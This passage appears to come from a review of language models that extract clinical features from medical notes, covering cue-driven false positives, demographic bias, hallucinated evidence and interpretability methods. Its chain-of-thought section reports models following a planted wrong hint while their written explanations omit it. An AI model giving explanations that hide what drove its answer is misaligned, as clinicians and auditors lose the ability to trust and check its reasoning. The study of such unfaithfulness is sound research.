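This 37-point gap does not prove that mentions of alcohol cause the errors, because the notes of people who drink may differ in other ways. The team therefore removed the mentions and ran the models again. The table gives the false-positive rates in per cent.

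| Model | Notes with alcohol use: original | Alcohol mentions removed | Other notes: original | Alcohol mentions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no examples | 66.2 | 55.2 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama-70B, three examples | 48.3 | 38.6 | 11.7 | 16.2 |
| Med42-70B (a medical version of Llama), three examples | 66.9 | 53.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 62.8 | 51.7 | 46.9 | 45.1 |
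| Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 32.4 | 26.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

For Llama-70B without examples, the rate in notes with alcohol use fell by 11 points, or 16 notes. But it also fell by almost 4 points in the other notes, some of which probably mention alcohol too, as in "denies alcohol". The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed by only about 7 points, to 30. It narrowed for every model in the table, by 6 to 14 points, so mentions of alcohol cause some of the false positives. But more than half of the gap remained for every model except Qwen.

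Smoking may explain part of the remainder. If either cue is enough to produce a false positive, deleting one will have little effect while the other remains. The results for Llama-70B without examples fit this explanation. In the 86 notes that recorded both alcohol use and smoking, removing the alcohol cue reduced false positives from 63 to 56, or by 8 percentage points. In the 59 that recorded alcohol use but not smoking, it reduced them from 33 to 24, or by 15 percentage points. These groups are small, and the team did not report the rates with both cues removed. A later study, *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), found that removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's drug-use answers.

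The deletions may also have left traces. An invented example in the 2025 paper reads "Patient occasionally uses alcohol", and the annotation marks only "alcohol" as the mention. Deleting that word would leave "Patient occasionally uses", which suggests drug use. Sakib and colleagues do not say how much of each sentence they removed. The notes may also contain other cues, such as homelessness or earlier treatment for addiction, and some of the annotations may be wrong.

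The team then tried to reduce the false positives with better prompts and with fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled notes. These are the results for Llama, again in per cent:

| Method | Notes with alcohol use | Other notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no examples | 66.2 | 28.8 | 37.4 |
| 70B, three examples | 48.3 | 11.7 | 36.6 |
| 70B, up to eight examples | 45.5 | 10.8 | 34.7 |
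| 70B, warnings | 40.7 | 5.4 | 35.3 |
| 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8 | 6.8 | 27.0 |
| 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| 8B, after fine-tuning | 32.4 | 12.2 | 20.2 |

When the prompt warned the model never to assume that one behaviour implies another, false positives became less common in both groups, but the gap between the groups stayed at 35 points. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap somewhat and fine-tuning narrowed it more, but a fine-tuned model no longer performs zero-shot extraction.

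A prompt can also reduce false positives just by making the model more reluctant to report drug use. Sakib and colleagues did not report sensitivity, so their results do not show how many drug users the model missed with each method. All the models in this study date from 2024.

### Differences between groups of patients

Extraction errors can also be more common in one group of patients than in another. In notes with alcohol use, Llama-70B prompted without examples wrongly reported drug use for 74 of 104 men (71%) and 22 of 41 women (54%). Because the sample included so few women, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 0 to 35 percentage points. In notes without alcohol use, the rates were almost equal (28% for men and 29% for women). Qwen-72B made errors more often for women who drank (68%) than for men who drank (61%).

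These comparisons involve different patients, so they do not show that the models responded to sex. The men may have drunk more heavily, for example. A swap test removes such differences by changing only the patient's sex or race. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* applies a standard called counterfactual fairness, which requires that a model's output be the same if only the person's demographic attribute were different. Researchers have to leave out cases where the swap would be implausible, as *EQUITRIAGE* does with pregnancy and prostate complaints.

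Sakib and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed that a patient had each of 16 diseases. The prompt stated the patient's sex, and the team ran it once for each sex. The answer changed in 25.1% of cases overall, ranging from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. With a reworded prompt, the overall figure was 21.2%. But the team did not edit the summaries, so one version of the prompt could contradict the pronouns in the text. That contradiction may have caused some of the changes. The team also did not report how often answers changed between runs of the same prompt.

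Newer models have shown smaller effects, but in different tasks. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. It found ten significant differences in diagnostic accuracy between groups with basic prompts and none with step-by-step reasoning. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all changed some of their recommendations for dental X-rays when the prompt included a race or sex. The largest average shift was less than 6% of the width of one category, but individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average like this.

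*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* evaluated extraction itself and scored models separately for each demographic group. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women. A much smaller Llama model had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients, but some groups contained very few people.

A swap test cannot detect every difference of this kind, because it keeps the rest of the note the same. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* points out that clinicians may document patients of different races differently and use more stigmatising language about some groups. A model that ignores a patient's race could still make more mistakes in one group if that group's notes are vaguer. To detect this, a team also needs chart-review scores for each group.

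### Negation, removal and hedging in newer models

Current models handle simple negation well. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that judges whether a report supports a claim, contradicts it or does not address it. Jev got 125 of 131 constructed items right. The researchers then corrected three labels and simplified one claim, which raised the total to 129. In the revised set, Jev answered all 22 items with direct negation correctly, but it failed on a double negation about "the absence of a left pleural effusion". In another case of treating an unmentioned finding as a denied one, Jev judged that a chest report with the words "No acute osseous abnormality" contradicted a claim about a broken femur, which the report did not cover.

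In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) edited 300 CT and MRI reports and had models summarise the original and edited versions for patients. When they removed findings, the summaries by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reflected the change in 87% to 90% of cases. When they replaced terms, for example "mild" with "severe", GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the changes in only about 40% of cases and partly in another 42% to 43%.

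The 40% probably understates how well the model would answer a direct question about a changed detail, because some reports contained as many as 16 replacements and summaries for patients are meant to leave out details. GPT-5 did the scoring and agreed with radiologists only moderately, about as well as two radiologists agreed with each other.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested how a model summarises diagnoses that a note mentions only as possibilities. A language model rewrote a passage in each patient's record without changing its meaning, then added an unsupported diagnosis as an open possibility. Gemma 4, a 2026 model, summarised the record with and without the addition. When the added diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, it appeared only in the summary of the record with the addition in 24.6% of cases. The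 rate was 16.1% for diagnoses that rarely accompany the main one, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and a summary presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of the pairs. Listing the diagnosis as possible is a fair account of the edited record, but it would become an extraction error if a program counted "possible" as "yes".

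### Side effects of an edit

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. A clinician reviewed 24 of the edits by Liu and colleagues and judged that only 14 added a diagnosis that the record did not support. The team had chosen the diagnoses from ICD codes, but a diagnosis can fit a patient even if it was not coded.

Edits can also make a note unnatural, so that the model responds to the editing and not to the missing evidence. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, showed this with Mistral Small 3.2, a 2025 model. The model read short synthetic notes and decided whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as the start of treatment, or declined to answer. When an editor deleted the timing information without leaving a trace, the share of notes for which the model gave an answer fell from 75.6% to 27.7%.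 In other notes, Andrew left the text intact and only added a sentence saying that the timing cue had been omitted, and the share fell from 58.9% to zero.

A model could pass a deletion test by reacting to a placeholder such as "[REMOVED]". Andrew guards against side effects with a control edit, as do Liu and colleagues. In this edit, the same editor rewords the passage but keeps the evidence. If the answer changes after the deletion but not after the control edit, the rewording is a less likely cause. Andrew's deletions also changed the order of events in some notes, so the control does not completely isolate the effect of the missing evidence.

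Edited notes may also be easier for a model to read correctly than ordinary ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a language model checking clinical notes for errors scored 0.939 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians curated. Constructed errors tend to be cleaner, with one clear mistake per note.

Deleting one sentence can remove several cues. Without "Drinks four beers a night", the example note is shorter and contains less about the man's habits in general. The researcher can instead replace the sentence with one of similar length, such as "Eats four eggs a day", or change only the amount he drinks. If these edits affect the answer differently, that helps show which part of the sentence mattered.

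The effect of an edit is harder to interpret when the possible answers compete with one another, as in a question about the main reason for admission. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes cases in which removing information about a patient's skin moved a model towards a diagnosis of inguinal hernia. This happened because the skin information had favoured allergic and dermatological diagnoses and removing it weakened them, not because the model had treated healthy skin or a rash as evidence about hernias.

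### When a correlated cue is evidence

A model can reasonably use a correlated cue if the query asks for a judgement. Suppose 5% of all patients use illicit drugs, but 15% of heavy drinkers do. For "How likely is this patient to use illicit drugs?", the model should give a higher value for a heavy drinker, and deleting the mention of drinking from the note should lower it. But if the query asks what the note documents, a mention of drinking doesn't count as documentation of drug use. A model that answered "yes" for every heavy drinker would be wrong about 85% of them.

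In the drug-use task, models had to choose the status recorded in the note, so the false positives are errors. The 2026 test of 16 diseases is less clear-cut, because the model was told to consider "implicit clinical indicators" as well as explicit mentions. Sakib and colleagues treat sex as irrelevant to all 16 diseases, but some are more common in one sex, and a model could reasonably take that into account when the other evidence is weak. But differences in prevalence do not explain their results well, because gout, which is much more common in men, had the lowest flip rate.

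The same issue arises when a researcher deletes the word "diabetes" from a note but leaves "metformin". The correct answer is "yes" if the model is supposed to infer diabetes from the drug, as in the study of Portuguese notes, but "not documented" under Huang and colleagues' rule.

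## Reading the model's cited evidence, its reasoning and its internal states

Editing a note can show that a mention of alcohol changes an answer about drug use, but only if somebody thinks of testing alcohol. Looking at how the model reached its answer would be more direct. The weights of CHiLL's logistic regression are easy to read, but McInerney and colleagues list as one of CHiLL's limitations that the step where a language model fills in the columns "remains opaque". Researchers have tried to get around this by asking the model for the passage that supports its answer, reading the reasoning it writes, and examining the numbers it computes along the way.

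### Quotations and generated evidence

Evidence can be extractive, where the model copies a passage word for word, or generated, where it writes its own sentence, such as "The patient has a history of heart failure."

A program can check extractive evidence by searching the note for the quoted text, usually ignoring differences in capitals, spaces and line breaks. This would catch the invented "long-standing COPD" in Huang and colleagues' example. An exact search also rejects quotations with harmless changes, such as a typing error the model corrected while copying. A search that allows two wrong letters would accept those quotations, but it would also match "hypotension" to "hypertension". Even an exact match can mislead, because "acute fracture" appears in "no acute fracture". The program should therefore store the position of the match and show the reviewer the whole sentence.

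Generated evidence gives the program nothing to search for, so a person or a second model has to judge whether the note supports it. In their 2024 study of risk prediction, McInerney and colleagues first asked Flan-T5-XXL whether a report contained evidence of a condition. If the answer was "yes", a second prompt asked for the evidence. Clinicians rated 108 of the resulting snippets, of which 42 were generated rather than copied. A clinician compared those 42 with the reports and found five that were wholly or partly hallucinated:

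| Generated evidence | Content of the report | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a bleeding colon lesion | The patient no longer had the lesion | Hallucinated |
| The patient has a history of heart failure | Only a coronary bypass operation, in a text that seemed cut off | Hallucinated |
| The patient has a history of sepsis | Doctors wanted to rule out sepsis | Hallucinated |
| The patient has a mass in her breast | A mass in the header but not in the body | Partly hallucinated |
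| The patient had a brain tumor removed | A pituitary adenoma, which clinicians do not usually call a brain tumour | Partly hallucinated |

Five of 42 is 12% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 25%), and the model is now old. The kinds of error matter more than the rate. The clinicians had read each patient's record before seeing any evidence, and they remembered four of these five statements from it. McInerney and colleagues think some of the statements had been true of the patient at some point, though the report the model was reading did not support them. A reviewer who knows the patient may therefore approve a statement because it sounds familiar, even though the value would be wrong for a feature tied to a date, such as a bleeding lesion at admission.

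### Correcting answers with the source alongside

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested linked evidence in a realistic task. A New York hospital system keeps a research database on patients with inflammatory bowel disease, which junior doctors had filled by hand from records with a median of 269 notes per patient. The team had MedGemma 3, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Google, extract the same variables. For each value, the model returned a quotation and the number of the note it came from. Reviewers saw the value and could open the note with the passage highlighted.

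Four participants (two residents, a fellow and a medical student) each processed ten patients by hand and ten by correcting the model's output. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes. Accuracy, measured on 207 values under each condition, rose from 68% to 89%. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 10 percentage points in the paper's text and 8 in a figure caption, so accuracy clearly improved, but by an uncertain amount.

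Neuse and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of manual review to the burden of searching. A reader short of time may stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention, and the largest gains came in variables that required reading several notes. The study doesn't show how much the quotations contributed, because no group corrected the model's values without seeing them. The reference is also uncertain because one clinician made it. When two manual reviewers agreed on a value, the reference matched it 81% of the time according to the methods section, but 100% according to the discussion.

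A more basic problem with linked evidence is that the model supplies no quotation when it misses a value, and in this interface the reviewer then had nothing to correct. In a separate benchmark on 12 variables, MedGemma's mean sensitivity was 59%. It extracted no values for three of the variables, including family history of cancer, although the reference contained some. Invented values were rarer: the model supplied a value where the reference had none in only 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%). Neuse and colleagues recommend that future versions let reviewers add missed values.

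### What a genuine quotation proves

A quotation can be genuine and still fail to support the answer. In the MedicalBench study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 mistakenly answered "yes" for an old heart attack based on the words "myocardial infarction", which an automatic search would have found in the note. Other answers need more than one passage. For one concept in the benchmark, a biopsy of a thoracic vertebra through the skin, the evidence had to include both a passage recording the biopsy and another, 1,446 tokens away, recording a procedure that surgeons usually perform through the skin.

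Even a quotation that fully supports the answer shows only that the answer is supportable. It doesn't show that the passage produced it. Take the model from the first section that answers the question about enlarged hearts by looking for heart failure. If the researcher now requires a quotation for every "yes", the results for the same 1,000 patients are:

| Condition of patient | Number | Model's answer | Quotation |
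|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80 | yes (right) | A genuine sentence about the size of the heart |
| Heart failure only | 20 | yes (wrong) | A sentence about heart failure, or an invented one |
| Enlarged heart only | 20 | no (wrong) | None |
| Neither | 880 | no (right) | None |

Checking the quotations would expose the 20 false positives, and correcting them would raise precision from 0.80 to 1.00. But sensitivity would stay at 0.80, and the patients the feature missed would still all be ones without heart failure. The 80 genuine quotations would look like proof that the model had used the heart's size to answer.

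A quotation can influence a model's answer only if it comes before the answer, because the model generates each token from the text before it. In the 2024 study by McInerney and colleagues, the quotation came after the answer, so it could not have influenced it. When Yang and colleagues turned retrieved evidence into short statements and added them to the prompt, GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.72. The full note was still in the prompt, though, so other passages could also have affected the answers.

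A stricter design uses one step to select passages and another to answer from those passages alone. The 2024 risk model works roughly this way. A smaller language model scores each snippet separately, and the prediction depends only on the average score, so a clinician can see exactly how much each snippet contributed. However, the clinician still can't see how the snippets were selected, and the restriction lowers performance. The same type of risk model had an AUROC of 0.733 with Flan-T5-XXL's snippets and 0.795 with the sentences of the record itself.

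### Written reasoning

Many models can also write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, with the answer. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately describe how a model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince the user. A clinician can judge whether a chain of thought is plausible by reading it, but needs an experiment to find out whether it is faithful.

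In one kind of experiment, researchers add something to the prompt to influence the model's answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the addition. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. Clinical notes can contain similar hints, such as a referring doctor's mistaken diagnosis.

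Some researchers object that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because an explanation may report real steps and leave one out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites this position. However, the omitted step may be the shortcut that someone auditing a feature needs to find.

Another kind of experiment removes what the explanation cites. Afolabi and colleagues deleted the content of one reasoning step at a time from the question, then asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, so a few lucky changes are enough to produce a high rate. The deletions did more harm than good overall, lowering ChatGPT's average accuracy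 by two percentage points.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models, most of them small or old, on 150 MedQA questions. Each model named about five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers removed these concepts from the question one at a time. The answer changed in 23.3% of cases. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), and less often when the model answered the question consistently across runs. Bolla and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency are misleading signs of faithful reasoning.

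A simpler explanation for much of this is that the models' answers are unstable. The paper's score counts every change of answer as an effect of the deletion, without subtracting the changes that occur when nobody edits the question. The least consistent model, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of its runs on average. A model with unstable answers would change them often after any deletion and so appear more faithful. In the paper's worked example, two of the three concepts counted as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions that do not appear in the paper's summary of the case, so it is unclear what was deleted.

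Deleting one cue may also have little effect while another remains, as with the mentions of alcohol and smoking in the drug-use notes, so a low score may only reflect how much evidence the text contains. The planted hints avoid this problem because the researchers know what changed the answer, and they are the stronger evidence that explanations omit causes.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the effect each concept in a medical question has on a model's answer with the effect the model's explanations imply. GPT-3.5's explanations were moderately faithful, scoring 0.50, and those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less faithful. For one question, a model's explanations seldom mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although it had one of the largest effects on the answer.

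Written reasoning can still influence an answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tested two medical models that read both images and text. Changing one clinical attribute in their stated reasoning changed 32.5% of previously correct answers in one model and 46.0% in the other. Both models followed the edited claim more often when it appeared in their own reasoning than when it appeared in a new prompt (by 39.8 percentage points in one model and 4.9 in the other). These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because a model can use both what it wrote and what it left out.

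All these experiments used exam-style or image questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that the test by Afolabi and colleagues has no version for free text. Extraction may give more faithful reasoning, since the answer often appears in a single sentence, but these studies cannot confirm that. A chain of thought is most useful when it reveals a mistake. If a model writes "the patient takes metformin, so she has diabetes", a researcher has found a rule to test. Researchers learn much less from reasoning that looks sound.

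### Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching

As a model processes a note, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have several ways of relating these activations to concepts.

A probe is a small classifier used to predict a property, such as whether the patient has heart failure, from a language model's activations. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, but the language model may not use it.

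A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that represents the activations as a combination of many components, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one recognisable concept. Researchers identify that concept by reading the passages that activate the latent most strongly.

To find out whether the model uses the information in its internal states, researchers have to intervene on those states. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. In steering, they increase or decrease a latent during a run.

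Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, patched OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When they asked it to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis, the patient was female in 94% of cases, compared with about 76% in the US population. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and copied the activations of "Male" at layer 18 to the last part of the disease's name in the original prompt. To measure the effect of a patch, they used

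(p* − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it. A rise from 0.06 to 0.95, for example, gives a score of 0.95. When the team at least doubled the strength of the copied activations, every invented patient was male. Race was harder to change because the relevant activations were spread over several layers.

They then used patching on a task closer to feature extraction. The model read 1,000 summaries of hospital stays of women with anxiety and judged whether each patient was at risk of depression. The team had replaced words such as "she" with "patient" and assigned a sex by patching. The model answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often for patients it treated as female than for those it treated as male. In a similar test of race, the difference between Black and white patients was 8.3 points. When the prompt stated the sex or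 race instead, the differences were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race. Stating the sex in the prompt would therefore have been enough to find that effect. The larger effect of patching for race may reflect an implicit association or the doubled strength of the patch.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents to two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They looked for latents that predicted a patient's race from MIMIC-III discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mention race. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It activated on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

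Ahsan and Wallace increased this latent while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger. Increasing latents for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the explanations gave race as a reason, although race was the only thing the researchers had changed. One explanation referred to stress, anxiety and medication instead.

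The 51 and 80 points do not measure how much race affects ordinary answers. The team chose the strength of the steering partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. Their tests on edited summaries give a better idea of the size. They inserted "African-American" or "white" into the same text, asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition, and compared

logit(yes) − logit(no),

which is the logarithm of p(yes)/p(no). The average difference between the two versions was 0.15 for cocaine abuse in the smaller model and 0.51 for uterine fibroids in the larger. In terms of CHiLL's continuous value, a patient with 0.50 in the white version would have about 0.54 or 0.62 in the other. Shifts of this size would seldom change a yes/no answer, but they would enter a regression on the continuous values.

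Setting the latent to zero worked only in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and zeroing the latent reduced it to 46%. In the tests with real summaries, zeroing all the race-related latents changed the model's preference for "yes" or "no" by at most 2.9%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference between the races in four of five tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

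Latent labels also need checking. A public database labelled one latent "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge summaries it was active on heart valve replacements. A hospital that relied on the public label would misinterpret this latent's activity in its own model.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found that how strongly neurons activate can also be a poor guide to how much they influence a model's answer. The team asked three open models to infer patients' race from MIMIC-III sentences that mentioned only a language or country. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. One group of its neurons, associated with Asian countries and languages, was consistently active during these errors. Yet the predictions changed more when the team reversed a different, less active group associated with explicit words such as "Asian". Reversing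 this second group gave about 80% of the misclassified patients the correct label. The paper reports this result only for the misclassified patients, so it does not show how many correct answers the same change would make wrong.

These studies looked at race and sex. To test the "enlarged heart" feature, a researcher could take reports that mention either an enlarged heart or heart failure, but not both, and find the activations that distinguish them. The researcher could then patch the heart failure activations into a report on a patient with a normal heart. If the value for "enlarged heart" rose, the model would be using heart failure as a cue. But the two conditions are medically related, and their activations may overlap so much that a patch changes both.

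### Access to the model

Each method requires a different degree of access:

| Method | Access needed | With a closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking quotations | Text output | Possible |
| Testing written reasoning with hints or deletions | Text output, including the reasoning | Possible if the provider shows the reasoning |
| Editing the reasoning itself | Permission to insert text as the model's own | Depends on the provider |
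| Calculating CHiLL's continuous value | Token probabilities | Depends on the provider |
| Training a probe | Activations | Not possible for outsiders |
| Using a sparse autoencoder | Activations and an autoencoder for that model | Not possible for outsiders |
| Patching or steering | Ability to change activations during a run | Not possible for outsiders |

This is why Ahsan and colleagues studied OLMo, although the bias that prompted their work was found in GPT-4. CHiLL could have inspected Flan-T5-XXL in the same way but did not.

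Open models also have drawbacks. Most of the models in these studies of internal states have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, while the best extraction results often come from larger or closed models. Regulations can narrow the choice further, as they did for Neuse and colleagues, who had to exclude DeepSeek R1 and Qwen and were left with two candidates. A team also cannot study a small open model and apply the findings to a closed one, because models can make different errors. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, Llama and Qwen mostly mistook white patients for Asian, while Mistral mostly mistook them for Black.

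A hospital that expects to inspect its model should therefore choose an open one from the start. But if a closed model extracts a feature much more accurately, it is hard to justify giving up that accuracy to be able to run a probe, especially since the hospital can test many of the same suspicions with edited notes.

### Whether the mechanism has to be known

One can argue that this inspection is unnecessary. Doctors order laboratory tests without knowing the chemistry behind them, because somebody has measured how often the results are right. On this view, a feature with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 in a careful chart review is good enough, whatever happens inside the model.

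But a chart review supports those figures only for notes like the ones in the sample. The model that looks for heart failure had an F1 of 0.80 when 80 of the 100 patients with an enlarged heart also had heart failure. In a hospital with 100 cases of each condition but only 40 patients with both, the same model and query would find 40 true cases, miss 60 and wrongly flag 60, giving an F1 of 0.40. A team could have predicted this drop if it knew about the shortcut, but not from the first score alone.

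Laboratory tests have the same weakness, and their accuracy can vary between groups of patients. But laboratory staff usually know which substance a test reacts with, and therefore what else might cause a false result. Nobody has a comparable list of causes for a language model. Any word in the note could influence the model's answer, and the notes change whenever a hospital adopts a new template.

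The reply would be stronger if internal inspection could supply that list, but so far it cannot. Researchers choose latents and neurons by looking at samples of text, so their findings may also fail on new notes. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent that had a large effect when steered but explained little of the difference between races in realistic tasks. A team that trusted the latent alone would have expected removing it to solve the problem.

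Checking outcomes can therefore be enough for a verifiable feature, even if the team doesn't know the mechanism. The sample must come from the population in which the team will use the feature, and it must include enough patients who have the condition without what usually accompanies it. In the first hospital, a random sample of 200 charts would contain only about eight patients with just one of the two conditions. Deliberately sampling 50 such patients would expose the shortcut, because the model would be wrong about all of them. Quotations, written reasoning and latents can suggest which accompanying factors to look for. No reader can verify a feature such as "at risk of death" in the record, so the team cannot draw such a sample, and the case for understanding the mechanism is much stronger.

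## What a prediction model built on the features can reveal

Most extracted features become inputs to a prediction model. A feature can improve predictions even if it does not measure what its name says, so one cannot conclude from good predictions and medically sensible weights that the language model answered the queries correctly. In the CHiLL paper, McInerney and colleagues found that regressions on extracted features predicted readmission and death in hospital about as well as regressions on the diagnosis codes, or better. They also give an example in which the prediction was right although one feature had influenced it incorrectly.

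### The weights and a radiologist's expectations

The CHiLL team compared the weights with judgements that their radiologist had made in advance. For each of the 105 X-ray features, the radiologist had marked which of 12 findings it should help to predict. The team then ranked the features by weight for each finding and checked whether the marked ones came out on top. These are seven of the 12 findings:

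| Finding | Top feature was a marked one | Share of marked features in the top ten | AUC of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (the middle of the chest) | yes | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | yes | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | no | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Oedema | no | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) | yes | 0.60 | 0.61 |
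| Support devices | no | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Lung opacity | no | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The AUC treats marked features as the positive cases, so a value of 0.5 would mean no agreement. On average, the weights agreed only moderately with the radiologist, and for lung opacity they mostly disagreed.

The perfect score for an enlarged cardiomediastinum depends on a single marked feature, "Does this patient have an enlarged cardiomediastinal silhouette?", which almost repeats the finding. McInerney and colleagues excluded two other findings from the results because each corresponded exactly to a feature. They kept cardiomegaly, although the list of features includes "enlarged heart".

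A low AUC is weak evidence against the features. Several of them describe nearly the same thing, such as an enlarged heart and an increased cardiothoracic ratio, and a regression may split the weight among them. Rare signs tend to get small weights however well the language model extracts them. The list the radiologist wrote in advance was also not exhaustive, as the team acknowledges.

A high AUC is only weak evidence that the features measure what was asked. The radiologist expected an enlarged cardiac silhouette to support oedema, because a failing heart lets fluid build up in the lungs. If the column for enlarged cardiac silhouette tracked heart failure instead, it would probably get a larger weight for oedema than a correct column would, and so agree even better with the radiologist's expectation.

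### Three odd results

In the readmission model, coronary atherosclerosis (narrowing of the heart's arteries) was one of the top features when the language model filled in the columns, but not when the values came from diagnosis codes. McInerney and colleagues thought it made no sense as a top feature and suspected extraction errors. That is plausible, but the comparison replaced all the condition columns at once, so the weight may instead have shifted because a related column had become less accurate. Replacing only the atherosclerosis column with values from diagnosis codes would help distinguish the two explanations.

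A second odd result involved apical lucency, a dark area at the top of the lung that suggests a pneumothorax. A pneumothorax can cause atelectasis, so the feature's weight for predicting atelectasis should have been positive, but it was negative. The team guesses that radiologists who find a pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, often do not look for atelectasis or do not report it. If so, the feature could be entirely faithful. The negative weight would correctly reflect that these reports mention atelectasis less often, but it would be little evidence of whether the patients had it.

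The features also helped reveal the wrong oedema label described earlier. The radiologist looked at the features behind the prediction to find out why it disagreed with the label. The top ones, "alveolar filling process" and "alveolar fluid", described the report accurately but more often indicate pneumonia, so deciding whether the label was wrong required reading the report itself. The team picked this report because oedema seemed to apply at first glance, so it does not show how often checking a disagreement would prove the model right.

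A counter-intuitive weight can have several explanations, each of which calls for a different check. McInerney and colleagues list three: the language model extracted the feature wrongly, the data contain a correlation that does not hold in general, or, less likely in their view, the expert's expectation was mistaken. The problem can also lie in the outcome label, as with atelectasis, or in overlapping features, which can distort one another's weights.

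| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong extraction | Read notes in which the feature disagrees with a code or another source |
| Correlation peculiar to these data | Refit the regression on another hospital or period |
| Mistaken expectation | Compare with studies in which people recorded the feature |
| Faulty outcome label | Take the outcome from another source, such as the X-ray image |
| Overlapping features | Refit without the features that overlap |

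Researchers are unlikely to check a weight this carefully if it looks right, and they can find a plausible explanation for many weights. CHiLL's query about life-threatening conditions had one of the lowest weights for readmission, and the team writes that this agrees with intuition. A high weight would have been just as easy to explain, since very sick patients are often readmitted.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

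Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which make a prediction in two steps. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a function g turns an X-ray into values for named concepts such as "bone spurs", and a function f predicts the severity of arthritis from those values alone. Researchers can train f on the true concept values (independent training), train g first and then f on its output (sequential training), or train both together (joint training). CHiLL is closest to sequential training, because the language model is fixed before the regression is trained on its answers.

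A concept leaks if its predicted value carries more information about the outcome than its true value does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

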